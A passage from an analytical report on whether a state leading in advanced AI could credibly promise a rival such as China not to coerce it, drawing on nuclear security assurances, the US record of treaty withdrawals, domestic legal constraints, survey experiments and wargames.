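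Libya is a weaker legal case than Ukraine but possibly a more worrying precedent for a rival of the United States. In 2011, new American officials faced a new crisis and had a reason to use force that seemed good to them, so American leaders did not need to have planned a betrayal in 2003. A Chinese reader could expect an American promise about AI to fail in the same way, particularly if it had no clause about humanitarian intervention.

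### Whether assurances affect proliferation

Jeffrey Knopf's edited volume, *Security Assurances and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2012), uses case studies of countries that considered building nuclear weapons to examine whether assurances made them less likely to do so. It finds that assurances sometimes helped, usually alongside other incentives, and that their effect depended heavily on the country and on whether it believed the promise. Case studies can show what officials discussed, but those officials usually had several reasons for their choice, so it is hard to tell how much the assurance contributed.

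*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, combines a statistical comparison of countries over time with a case study of South Korea. Countries with a security guarantee from a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. This is evidence that commitments can change behaviour, although powerful states may prefer to protect countries that were unlikely to build a bomb anyway.

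We can infer little from either result about a pledge from a leading AI state. Bleek and Lorber studied promises to defend an ally against another country, and the ally often had American troops on its territory as evidence of the promise. A leading AI state would be asking a rival to trust the country it feared. Negative assurances are also difficult to test statistically, because the nuclear powers gave them to nearly all non-nuclear members of the NPT at once, leaving few similar countries without them for comparison. The outcome is also different, since a country that decides not to build a bomb has usually not been weighing an immediate attack on the state that made the promise.

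### China's proposal for a mutual pledge

In July 2024 China proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers negotiate a treaty or issue a political statement on mutual no-first-use. Under the main treaty terms in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), each party would promise never to use nuclear weapons first against another. The treaty would have no time limit and allow no reservations, but a party could leave if "extraordinary events" put its supreme interests at risk. The published terms do not provide for inspections or define first use.

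China had already given the other four powers a draft treaty in 1994. A statement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs shows that China was still listing the initiative among its proposals when the NPT review conference met in April 2026, so the other powers had evidently not accepted it by then.

Washington has reason to be wary of China's proposal for a mutual no-first-use pledge. The United States protects Japan and South Korea partly by leaving open the option of using nuclear weapons first, and China's conventional forces near its own coast have become very strong. A mutual pledge would therefore restrict the United States more than China in the war both worry about most. NATO had the same objection to the Soviet pledge of 1982. China may be sincere, but the proposal doesn't prove it because it also serves China's military interests.

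An AI pledge would reverse these positions. The United States, as the likely leader, would offer the rule, and China would look for a hidden advantage in it.

### An AI non-coercion pledge, clause by clause

The nuclear texts are a reasonable starting point for drafting such a pledge. The wording in the right-hand column below is illustrative, and no government has proposed it.

| What the pledge must define | Nuclear model | Possible wording for AI |
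|---|---|---|
| Acts | Use of a nuclear weapon and, in some texts, the threat of use | No disabling of another party's nuclear forces, government or essential civilian services, and no threat to do so |
| Systems | Nuclear weapons | Any operation that depends on advanced AI, and any weapon that AI helped to design |
| States | Non-nuclear members of the NPT, or all parties to a treaty | All parties, with or without nuclear weapons |
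| Retaliation | Exceptions for some allied, chemical or biological attacks | Proportionate self-defence after an armed attack, but no pre-emption |
| Disputes | A duty to consult | A duty to consult within days of a complaint |
| Leaving | Allowed after "extraordinary events" | Allowed only after long notice |
| Covert use | No separate clause | The ban covers secret acts and anyone acting for a party |

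Coercion is harder to define than the use of a nuclear weapon. The signatories of the Budapest Memorandum tried to define economic coercion as pressure intended to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests, which makes a breach depend on motive. Belarus, which had received the same promise, complained in 2013 that American sanctions violated it. The United States replied that the sanctions were meant to address human rights and proliferation, not to gain an advantage. A list of forbidden effects, such as shutting down a power grid, would leave less room to defend an act by its motive.

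*Before parity*, a China Books Review essay written before the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, takes this narrower approach. It responds to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The essay proposes that the United States promise not to target civilian infrastructure, and that China promise the same if one of its own models pulls ahead. These promises would be easier to agree on than a general ban on coercion, but they would not protect China's missile forces or its government, which Beijing would most fear losing.

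The nuclear no-first-use model fits AI poorly because AI is not a separate class of weapon. If the pledge covered only attacks by AI systems, the leader could use AI to invent a new missile and let humans fire it. If it covered everything AI had helped to design, it might soon cover an entire modern army. Defining the pledge by effects avoids part of the problem, since a ban on disabling China's nuclear forces would apply whatever means the leader used. *Before parity* also proposes a pause for defences to catch up whenever a new model crosses an agreed threshold. That would give a rival some protection that did not depend on the leader's later goodwill, but the two governments would have to agree on how to measure the threshold.

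A negative security assurance would be useless to China, because such assurances cover only states without nuclear weapons. A better model is a pledge among all the parties, as in China's 2024 draft. Agreeing on a pledge that covers territory would be harder. Ukraine pressed for the words "existing borders" in the Budapest Memorandum because Russia had previously recognised those borders only within a grouping of former Soviet states. Washington and Beijing could not copy the phrase without arguing over Taiwan. A pledge limited to each state's survival would avoid that argument, but it would not rule out the leading state using its AI in a conflict over Taiwan.

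India and the United States kept exceptions in their nuclear pledges for dangers they thought a nuclear threat might deter, and a leading AI state would want some exceptions too. But cyber operations between the leading state and its rival are already routine. After years of intrusions, either government could describe its next attack as a response, so a promise not to go "first" would mean very little. The pledge would need to forbid certain acts except in response to an armed attack. Even then, the leading state might claim that a rival was about to attack, as Warsaw Pact planners did in their written plans.

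Copying the withdrawal clause from China's draft no-first-use treaty into an AI agreement would be dangerous. The draft's published terms require no notice, whereas the NPT requires three months. The arrival of a decisive AI advantage could itself count as an extraordinary event that justifies withdrawal, which would free the leader exactly when its rival needed protection. A notice period of several years would be better on paper, but a state with a decisive advantage could ignore it.

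The nuclear texts have no separate clause on covert use, and they hardly need one, because a nuclear explosion is visible. AI-enabled coercion may not be. An operator could disable a network and make it look like an accident, or the leading state could privately show a rival government what its AI systems can do and ask for a concession. False accusations are also likely. If a Chinese power grid failed without explanation, the cause might be an American attack, a criminal group or a software fault, and Beijing might wrongly conclude that Washington had broken its word. A duty to consult, like the one in the Budapest Memorandum, would at least let China raise the complaint before it acted. But Washington would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty, and it might have to reveal secrets about its cyber operations to settle the matter.

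## The record of American withdrawals from agreements

A rival judging an American promise about AI would probably look at what happened to earlier ones. Since 2002 the United States has left four major security agreements and let a fifth expire. It also bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026, both times while the two governments were negotiating.

| Agreement | How it ended | Main reasons Washington gave | Was the other side complying? |
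|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Withdrawal, June 2002 | Missile threats from terrorists and smaller hostile states | Yes; Washington alleged no current breach |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Withdrawal, May 2018 | Limits that expired too soon and left out missiles | Yes, according to UN inspectors |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Withdrawal, August 2019 | A banned Russian missile; China's freedom to build the same kind | No |
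| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Withdrawal, November 2020 | Russian restrictions on flights | Only in part |
| New START, 2010 | Expiry, February 2026 | China's growing arsenal; Russian violations | Russia had stopped inspections but said it kept to the limits |

### Four arms-control treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the closest parallel to AI, because it limited a technology in which the United States led. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, saying that the treaty stopped the country from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. The Soviet Union had broken the treaty by building a radar in Siberia and admitted this in 1989, but Bush did not accuse Russia of a new violation. Russia responded to the withdrawal by abandoning START II, a treaty signed in 1993. According to Outlook India's *Can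 Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), START II would have eliminated long-range missiles with multiple warheads, but it never took effect.

In the two decades after it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States built only 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a Russian attack. In January 2025, President Trump ordered plans for a much larger shield that would also protect against major powers. This is an example of the type-shift problem, because a Russian leader in 2002 could have believed everything Bush said and still been wrong about where the withdrawal would lead.

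The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended differently, because Russia broke it first. The Obama administration said publicly in 2014 that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, and America's NATO allies backed the charge in 2018. Russia replied that the missile flew less than 500 kilometres. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) called the American case "contrived pretexts". That suspicion had some basis, since Trump also complained that the treaty did not bind China, and within weeks of leaving, the United States tested a missile the treaty would have banned. In August 2025 Russia dropped its own moratorium on deploying such missiles.

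The dispute over the Open Skies Treaty was smaller. Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's breakaway regions. Common Dreams (2020) reported that America's European allies still wanted to keep the treaty, which had allowed more than 1,500 flights. The Biden administration chose not to rejoin, and Russia left in December 2021.

New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 missiles and bombers. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, so letting it lapse broke no promise. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but President Putin later offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), Trump was noncommittal and wanted China in any new treaty. Fox News' *No limits, no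 inspections* (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, his under secretary for arms control, said an extension would not have helped the United States even if it had been legal.

The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said both sides wanted new talks soon. Six months later, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported no dialogue. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to "conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration set no limits, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

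### The Iran deal and its snapback clause

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to restrict its nuclear programme. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below weapons grade, keep a stockpile of at most 300 kilograms and admit inspectors. In return, the other governments would lift sanctions.

Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. He also cited documents that Israel had taken from Tehran about Iran's earlier weapons research. But the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said the next day that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. IAEA inspectors had been reporting this for more than two years, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. Iran stayed within the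 limits for another year, then began to exceed them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal worried mainly about Iranian cheating. They knew that Russia or China could veto new UN sanctions, so they wrote a "snapback" clause that a veto could not block. If any participant notified the Security Council of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

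The United States tried to use the clause in 2020. Nearly all the other Council members answered that it had given up the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause on 28 August 2025, weeks before it was due to expire. They offered a delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China called the procedure invalid and refused to recognise the result, so the clause restored the sanctions in law but did not ensure that every state would enforce them.

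Snapback is a good model for a penalty that doesn't depend on new agreement after a breach, but it could only be used against Iran. When the United States broke the deal in 2018, Iran had no comparable clause to invoke and could respond only by breaking the deal too. In an AI agreement, the automatic penalty would have to fall on the leading state, but a lagging state has few sanctions to restore.

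### Bombing during negotiations

American and Iranian negotiators held five rounds of talks in the spring of 2025 and scheduled a sixth for 15 June. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. On 19 June the White House said that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites about two days later. The United States had not promised to refrain from attacking during the talks. When Israel attacked, Trump's 60-day deadline for Iran had just passed, and the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations the day before.

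When the talks resumed in February 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said his country came with "a steady memory of the past year", as Shafaqna's *Latest news* (2026) reported. Iran was considering sending half of its highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest, according to Reuters' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative*. Trump wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether.

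On 26 February the Omani mediator announced "significant progress" and said technical talks would follow in Vienna the next week, though Iranian state television reported that Tehran would not send its uranium abroad (KIOS, *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal*, 2026). The United States and Israel attacked within two days. A memorandum ended the war in June.

The US and Iranian governments were still in contact on 9 November, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026). Three days later, Trump said he did not need a deal. He had already said he would bomb Iran again, because "long term, it's the only answer". Iran still has enriched uranium and has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites since 2025 (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026).

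Iran accepted limits and kept them, but the United States left the agreement anyway, and later negotiations did not protect Iran. The Chinese government could conclude that neither keeping an agreement with the United States nor negotiating with it would protect China. The comparison has limits, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and China has hundreds.

### Does a broken agreement damage the next promise?

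Scholars disagree about how withdrawals affect a state's reputation. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that people attribute an adversary's behaviour to its character when they dislike it and to circumstances when they like it. He was writing about resolve, and concluded that an adversary that backs down seldom gets a reputation for weakness, because observers assume it had no choice. If people judge promises the same way, a rival will attribute broken American promises to the country's character and kept ones to circumstances.

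In *Calculating Credibility*, Daryl Press examined crises of the 1930s and the Cold War and found that leaders judged a threat by the other side's power and interests at the time, and paid little attention to its past conduct. If he is right, leaving the INF Treaty did little harm to the credibility of later American promises. This would not help a leading AI state much, because Beijing would judge a promise of restraint by what Washington could gain from breaking it after pulling ahead. According to the bargaining models, that gain could be large.

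Mark Crescenzi, by contrast, defends the importance of reputation in *Of Friends and Foes* (2018). He and his colleagues had earlier argued that governments choosing an ally look at how a candidate has treated states similar to their own. Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth also think reputation matters, and their survey experiments suggest that it can attach to a leader as well as to a country. If it attaches mainly to leaders, Beijing could infer little about Trump's successor from Trump's record. But a promise from that successor would also be weak evidence of what the next president would do.

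These scholars disagree partly because they studied different things. Mercer and Press asked whether governments believed threats, while Crescenzi and his colleagues looked at how governments chose allies. None of them examined a powerful state's promise to spare its rival.

Averell Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* provides the best statistical evidence on leaving treaties. Schmidt collected 2,579 multilateral treaties from the United Nations register for 1945 to 2010, with 74,255 ratifications, and identified 222 cases in which one state was the first to leave a treaty while others stayed. For each year, he counted the treaties other countries joined that already had the departing state as a member. To isolate the effect of the exit, he compared the change in this number among the remaining members with the change among similar countries outside the treaty.

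Members joined 7.9% fewer such treaties, relative to non-members, in the seven years after an exit. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. The effect was larger when a major power left, and it did not depend much on whether the departing country changed its leader. Countries outside the treaty did not react. Schmidt concludes that governments respond to promises broken to them and largely ignore promises broken to others. After France left NATO's military arrangements in 1966, for example, the Soviet ambassador in Paris said Moscow would gladly sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France. But Moscow had its own reasons to welcome a split in NATO, so the statement is weak evidence that it considered France reliable.

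If Schmidt is right, China should care most about the agreements it was party to. It helped negotiate the Iran deal, and it belongs to the UN climate framework that Trump decided to leave in January 2026. It never joined the other four agreements in the table. But his data are a poor match for this question. Only nine of the 222 exits concerned security treaties, and he left out treaties between two countries, where it is often unclear who ended the agreement. None of the five American cases is in his sample. A 7.9% drop in treaty ratifications also can't be converted into a change in Beijing's trust in a promise about its survival.

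Iran's behaviour fits parts of both positions. It went back to negotiating in 2025 and 2026 despite the broken deal, as Press would expect of a weaker state under pressure. Yet its leaders kept referring to the earlier betrayal, and by October 2026 Araghchi saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage".

### The case for American credibility

A list of withdrawals leaves out the promises the United States kept. It finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, after decades of work under several administrations. It still carries out measures it agreed with Moscow during the Cold War to reduce nuclear risks, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. The crisis centres that grew out of these measures helped to reassure the Kremlin about American alerts on 11 September 2001.

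The most relevant promise the United States has kept may be President Kennedy's 1962 promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles left. He signed no treaty, and American agencies went on sponsoring sabotage and assassination plots there. But no American government invaded Cuba for the rest of the Cold War, although several would have liked to remove Fidel Castro and could easily have defeated his army. Soviet protection of Cuba was probably a major reason the United States kept the promise.

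Defenders of the United States can also point out that most of its exits followed the rules. It gave six months' notice for the three treaties it quit, and New START expired. Russia, by contrast, secretly built a banned missile while still in the INF Treaty. Even *Quitting International Agreements and Organizations* (2026), an essay critical of Trump's withdrawals, accepts that some were appropriate or fairly harmless.

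This answers the charge that the United States is lawless, and Russia's violations make the withdrawal from the INF Treaty much easier to defend. But this defence doesn't help a rival that needs a promise to last longer than a notice period. The withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also shows that a rival's good behaviour may not keep the United States in an agreement once it sees more to gain by leaving.

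### What domestic law could do

Congress and the courts might hold the United States to a promise even if foreign governments can't. An American president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty, but can make an executive agreement alone. The Iran deal was weaker still, because President Obama treated it as a nonbinding political commitment. While he was negotiating it, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders to warn them that the next president could cancel it, as Trump later did.

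A treaty would not have stopped him. The Constitution doesn't specify who can end one, and presidents have long claimed the power. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and Bush withdrew without asking the Senate. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, which he did as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Chinese leaders therefore know first-hand that a president can end a treaty alone. Senate approval still helps, because a treaty needs votes from both parties, which makes the next president less likely to want to leave.

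Congress has tried to make it harder for presidents to leave agreements. A 2019 law required the administration to warn Congress 120 days before notifying the other Open Skies members that it would withdraw. The administration notified them in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later argued that Congress had no power to impose the delay. A stricter 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and it bars spending money on a withdrawal. It is unclear who could sue if a president ignored it. A similar law for an AI pledge would also fail to prevent the main danger, which is that a president could break the agreement without leaving it.

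Patell and Guest therefore concentrate on the use of force itself. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 already requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of starting hostilities and to end them within 60 days unless Congress approves. Presidents have found ways around it. In 2011 the Obama administration said that months of air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities", and in 2025 the Trump administration said it did not need approval to bomb Iran. Patell and Guest note that officials partly justified the Iran strikes as defence of another country. A president could use the same argument to attack China on behalf of an ally.

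The prior consultation that Patell and Guest propose would close the 60-day gap, and a stronger bill would require Congress's approval. If a president acted anyway, Congress would struggle to respond. In 2020 both houses voted to stop Trump from using force against Iran without authorisation. He vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

Covert action is harder still to control. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can inform only eight senior members of Congress, and after 180 days can extend that secrecy by declaring that the circumstances persist. Patell and Guest suggest abolishing the extension and telling the armed services and foreign affairs committees about operations that amount to the use of force. These changes would constrain a president who wanted to stay within the law, but in January 1986 President Reagan approved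 secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. Congress learned of the sales about ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. A similar delay would be too long to protect a rival from a decisive attack.

Patell and Guest's proposed ban on waived reporting for secret weapons programmes would be stronger as a statute than as Pentagon policy, which the next Secretary of Defense could reverse. Even under a statute, a president could move the work to another agency or leave it with a private company, and officials could argue over which weapons count as derived from AI. Members of Congress told about a programme would be bound to secrecy, so they could not easily rouse the public anger that is supposed to deter the president. Patell and Guest also suggest a formal policy against first strikes, issued as a presidential memorandum or as rules for the armed forces,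 but a later president could easily cancel it.

A determined president could get past all of these measures. They would do more to restrain a president who was undecided, or one who needed help, because officers and officials may refuse a plainly illegal order. If AI systems could plan and carry out most of an attack, the president would need far fewer people to cooperate, and a law that worked by giving them grounds to refuse would be much less effective.

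## Experiments and wargames on whether people believe assurances

Historical cases can't show how a rival would have answered a different offer. Experimenters can get closer by giving similar people slightly different versions of the same crisis and comparing their answers. If the versions are assigned at random, any clear difference probably comes from the change in the text. But the participants are usually voters or students, and they have very little at stake.

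### Power and a record of restraint

In March 2018, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to act as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025 (*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*). In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China says it looks forward to peaceful relations, but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses.

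Some respondents read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others that China did. They also read about a 2020 deal in which China and Vietnam divided another group of islands. In one version China had kept to the deal, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam for more.

The respondents then judged whether China would keep challenging American forces even if the United States gave in. On a 0-to-4 scale of trust in China's assurance, Chinese superiority lowered the average by 0.18, while a record of restraint raised it by 0.34, from 1.72 to 2.06. Superiority also made China's threat more believable, by 0.40 on a similar scale, but the record of restraint made almost no difference to how believable the threat was.

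This agrees with the formal models, in which a state's promises become harder to believe as it gets stronger. But the effects were modest. The record of restraint explained only about 2% of the variation in people's trust. Even when China had kept its word to Vietnam, the average respondent thought China was about as likely as not to keep pushing.

The record also made people about 13% less willing to resist China's demand. Chinese superiority made them less willing to resist too, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. The result for superiority probably doesn't carry over to AI, because these respondents could give up some distant islands, whereas a government that feared for its survival would have nothing similar to concede.

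There was no sign that a good record helped a strong China less than a weak one. This is mildly encouraging for a leading AI state, although regional superiority falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage. The kind of record also matters. In the story, China had kept its word to a much weaker neighbour. By the same logic, Beijing might learn more from how Washington treats countries that can't retaliate than from how it treats China.

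Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro also point out that learning a state is restrained can prevent a war caused by uncertainty about its motives, but not one caused by a commitment problem. The exception is when the state values its reputation more than what it would gain by breaking its word.

One weakness of their design is that in the scenario where China pressed Vietnam, it had both gone back on a deal and behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have reacted to either. A survey experiment in May 2024 separated the two. 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. The build-up was the same for everyone, but half of them also read that it went against the country's earlier commitment to peace.

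Learning of the broken commitment lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 on a four-point scale. The share of people who said they would probably believe China fell by 18 percentage points. Belief in Japan's commitments dropped by only 0.16, and the share fell by 5 points, which could have been chance. This may be because people tend to blame a rival's bad behaviour on its character and an ally's on its circumstances. If Chinese respondents reacted the same way, a broken American promise would damage American credibility more in Beijing than in Tokyo.

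But the damage was narrow. Respondents were about as willing as before to work with either government, and on broader measures of trust and support China did no worse than Japan. A leading state that broke its word might lose little except the ability to make further promises, which a state with a decisive advantage would hardly need. The experiment also measured trust after a breach, so it can't show whether the prospect of losing that trust makes a promise more believable.

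### Would voters punish a broken promise?

A public pledge constrains a president only if somebody will punish him for breaking it. *Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, reports a survey experiment in which American respondents disapproved more of a president who promised to stay out of a foreign conflict and then joined it. Quek found a similar reaction in a 2017 experiment, but Takei and Paolino could not reproduce Levy's result in 2023. The punishment may depend on the year and the circumstances.

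Even the positive results have limited relevance to AI. A promise to stay out of a war protects the voters themselves, since they or their children might have to fight in it. The experiments therefore give little reason to dismiss Patell and Guest's doubt about promises made to an adversary.

The rival also has to recognize that the president would suffer politically at home. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who threatens the United States. Respondents correctly expected the leader to suffer at home for backing down, but they expected this as much of a dictator as of an elected leader and found the two threats equally credible. If people think about assurances in the same way, Washington can't count on elections to make its promises more convincing than Beijing's.

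### Which costs people find convincing

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each person read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Sending the threat cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants also read when X would bear the cost and whether it could recover any of it. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

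| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made the threat more believable in three of the four experiments. In the fourth, which tested instalment costs, the difference between a high cost and none could have been due to chance. A low cost helped only when X could recover it by carrying out the threat.

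In Quek's experiment on threats, a high sunk cost raised belief by 0.85, more than the 0.46 for tying hands. A costly assurance might work differently, and in Patell and Guest's model, sunk costs can't show restraint. If people judge assurances the way they judged Quek's threats, they may put too much trust in an expensive gesture that any kind of leader would make.

They might also trust a small deposit too much. Quek's respondents found even a low reducible cost persuasive, but in Patell and Guest's hypothetical, a deposit would restrain an aggressive leader only if it were very large.

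Comparisons within a row of the table are safer than comparisons between rows, because the four versions with no cost describe the same situation but their scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. Differences in wording alone therefore seem to have changed scores more than any cost did, except the high reducible one.

Quek had also studied sunk costs in 2016, using games played for money. Players who received a threat were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had sunk a cost to make it. The cost was only 2 out of 10, so this matches the later result for small gestures. About half of the players who received a free threat gave way, which is more than a theory of pure cheap talk would predict.

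### Bargaining when power is about to shift

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) reports a 2009 experiment in which 72 students played Fearon's model of preventive war for real money. They played in pairs that split a dollar in each round. Player A proposed a division. If player B rejected it, a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar in that round and every later one, and each of them lost 20 cents. B had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 30% from the second round on, so B represented the declining state.

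After each round, a computer randomly determined whether the pair would play another, with a 30% chance for half of the students and a 70% chance for the rest.

When the chance is 30%, the model predicts that B will accept a first offer of 73 cents. When it is 70%, B should reject even the whole dollar. Taking the dollar and then accepting worse terms is worth about $1.56 to B on average, while fighting immediately is worth about $2.13.

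The students played the whole series of games twice. In the second series, those who expected a long future rejected 63% of first offers, compared with 51% among those who expected a short one. That difference is weak evidence by itself, but it is much clearer for generous offers of at least 70 cents. Students who expected a long future rejected 61% of those offers, while students who expected a short one rejected 35%.

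This supports Fearon's account. It also goes against the advice that two sides cooperate better when they expect to keep dealing with each other. That advice comes mostly from games in which neither side's power changes. When one side is about to become much weaker, a long future gives it more to lose by waiting. A leading AI state that stressed how long the two states would have to coexist might make its rival more worried.

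The students didn't follow the model exactly. In the long-future group, the model predicts that B will reject every offer, but B accepted 39% of the generous ones. These players were more trusting than the model assumes, or perhaps slower to anticipate what would happen next. Inexperience seems to explain part of the gap, because the same group had rejected only 43% of generous offers in the first series. In the short-future group, A offered just 63 cents on average, so the model would predict many of the rejections there.

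Tingley also ran the long-future version with a game theory class. Students who played after a lecture on repeated games made higher offers than those who played before it. They also seemed to reject more offers, but that could have been chance. If experience and training bring people's play closer to the model's predictions, professional strategists may be more willing to fight than these students were.

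Players in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory game made the opposite mistake, as low initial trust did more harm than Kydd's theory predicts. The difference may be because they didn't know their partner's motives, whereas Tingley's players knew all the payoffs and only had to think ahead. People may be too suspicious of unknown motives and too relaxed about a shift in power that they can calculate, and a leading AI state would face both problems.

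Tingley didn't test assurances, and he left open whether promises between the players, or outside institutions, could have prevented the fighting. Players in the long-future group earned about $24 each for an hour, and those in the other group about $17, which is trivial compared with a country's survival. Nobody knows whether much higher stakes would have made B more cautious or more desperate.

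### From voters and students to officials

One objection is that voters and students don't decide whether to start wars. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro reply that officials tend to think further ahead than the public, so they should care more about what a rival will do after they give in. Their results were similar among the respondents who most resembled officials. Quek cites an experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer in which very senior elites responded to costly signals much as a national sample had, but that experiment was about threats rather than assurances.

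Elites and other people may react similarly to a signal but still make different decisions about war. Research suggests that elites are more patient and less inclined to gamble to avoid a loss. In Fearon's model, greater patience makes preventive war more attractive, while less willingness to gamble makes it less attractive. These experiments can't show which effect would be stronger in a real government.

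None of them sampled the Chinese public or Chinese officials. The most relevant evidence on how China would receive American promises about AI may still be historical. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro cite Thomas Christensen's study of the Korean War, which argues that Mao stopped believing American promises of restraint after American forces crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950, and concluded that war with the United States was inevitable whatever its diplomats said. The case covers only one leader in one war, but it involved a real decision with enormous stakes, and it fits the finding that growing power weakens assurances.

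### Wargames and tabletop exercises

In a wargame, players act as governments and respond to each other as a crisis develops. A tabletop exercise is usually a looser discussion of a scenario. Both can include experienced officials and give them far more choices than a survey can. But usually only a few groups play, every group is different, and the designers decide what the players know and can do. A game can reveal a reaction nobody had thought of, but it is a poor way to measure how common that reaction would be.

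In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, fear of a Chinese lead made some participants inclined to act against China's AI progress. That doesn't show whether a Chinese promise of restraint would have changed anyone's mind.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines the same rivalry through what it calls "informed speculation" rather than a game. It recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also advises Washington to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first, and to open a diplomatic channel with Beijing that covers AGI. These American analysts were imagining their own country falling behind, and Chinese planners who did likewise could reasonably make the same recommendations.

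The exercise CNAS proposes is about intervention, but the organisers could easily adapt it to test reassurance. Several groups would play the lagging side in the same scenario, some with no assurance, some with a public pledge, and some with a pledge backed by a deposit. The organisers could then compare how many groups in each set chose sabotage or attack. They would need a fair number of groups in each set, because with only one or two, a single hawkish player could account for the whole difference.

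CNAS also divides the arrival of AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. The second phase is the natural place to test a pledge, because the lagging side can still act. The game should then continue into the third phase, where the leading team must decide whether to keep its word. If teams that had sincerely promised restraint often changed their minds, that would be some evidence for Patell and Guest's type-shift problem.

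CNAS warns that the phases may blur together in reality, because AGI may arrive gradually or out of sight. This uncertainty is hard to reproduce in a game because the organisers usually have to tell the players what is happening. A team that is told for certain that its rival is a month from AGI lacks the doubt that might persuade a real government to wait, so such a game would probably make attacks look more likely than they are.

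## What Washington has said and offered on AI, and how Chinese strategists read it

No US administration has promised China that it would hold back if it gained a decisive lead in AI, and several have said they want the largest lead they can get. Since 2024, Washington has also reached a few smaller understandings with Beijing about AI risks. Chinese leaders have to judge American intentions from this mixed record.

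### The stated aim of dominance

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. A few weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales of the best AI chips to China.

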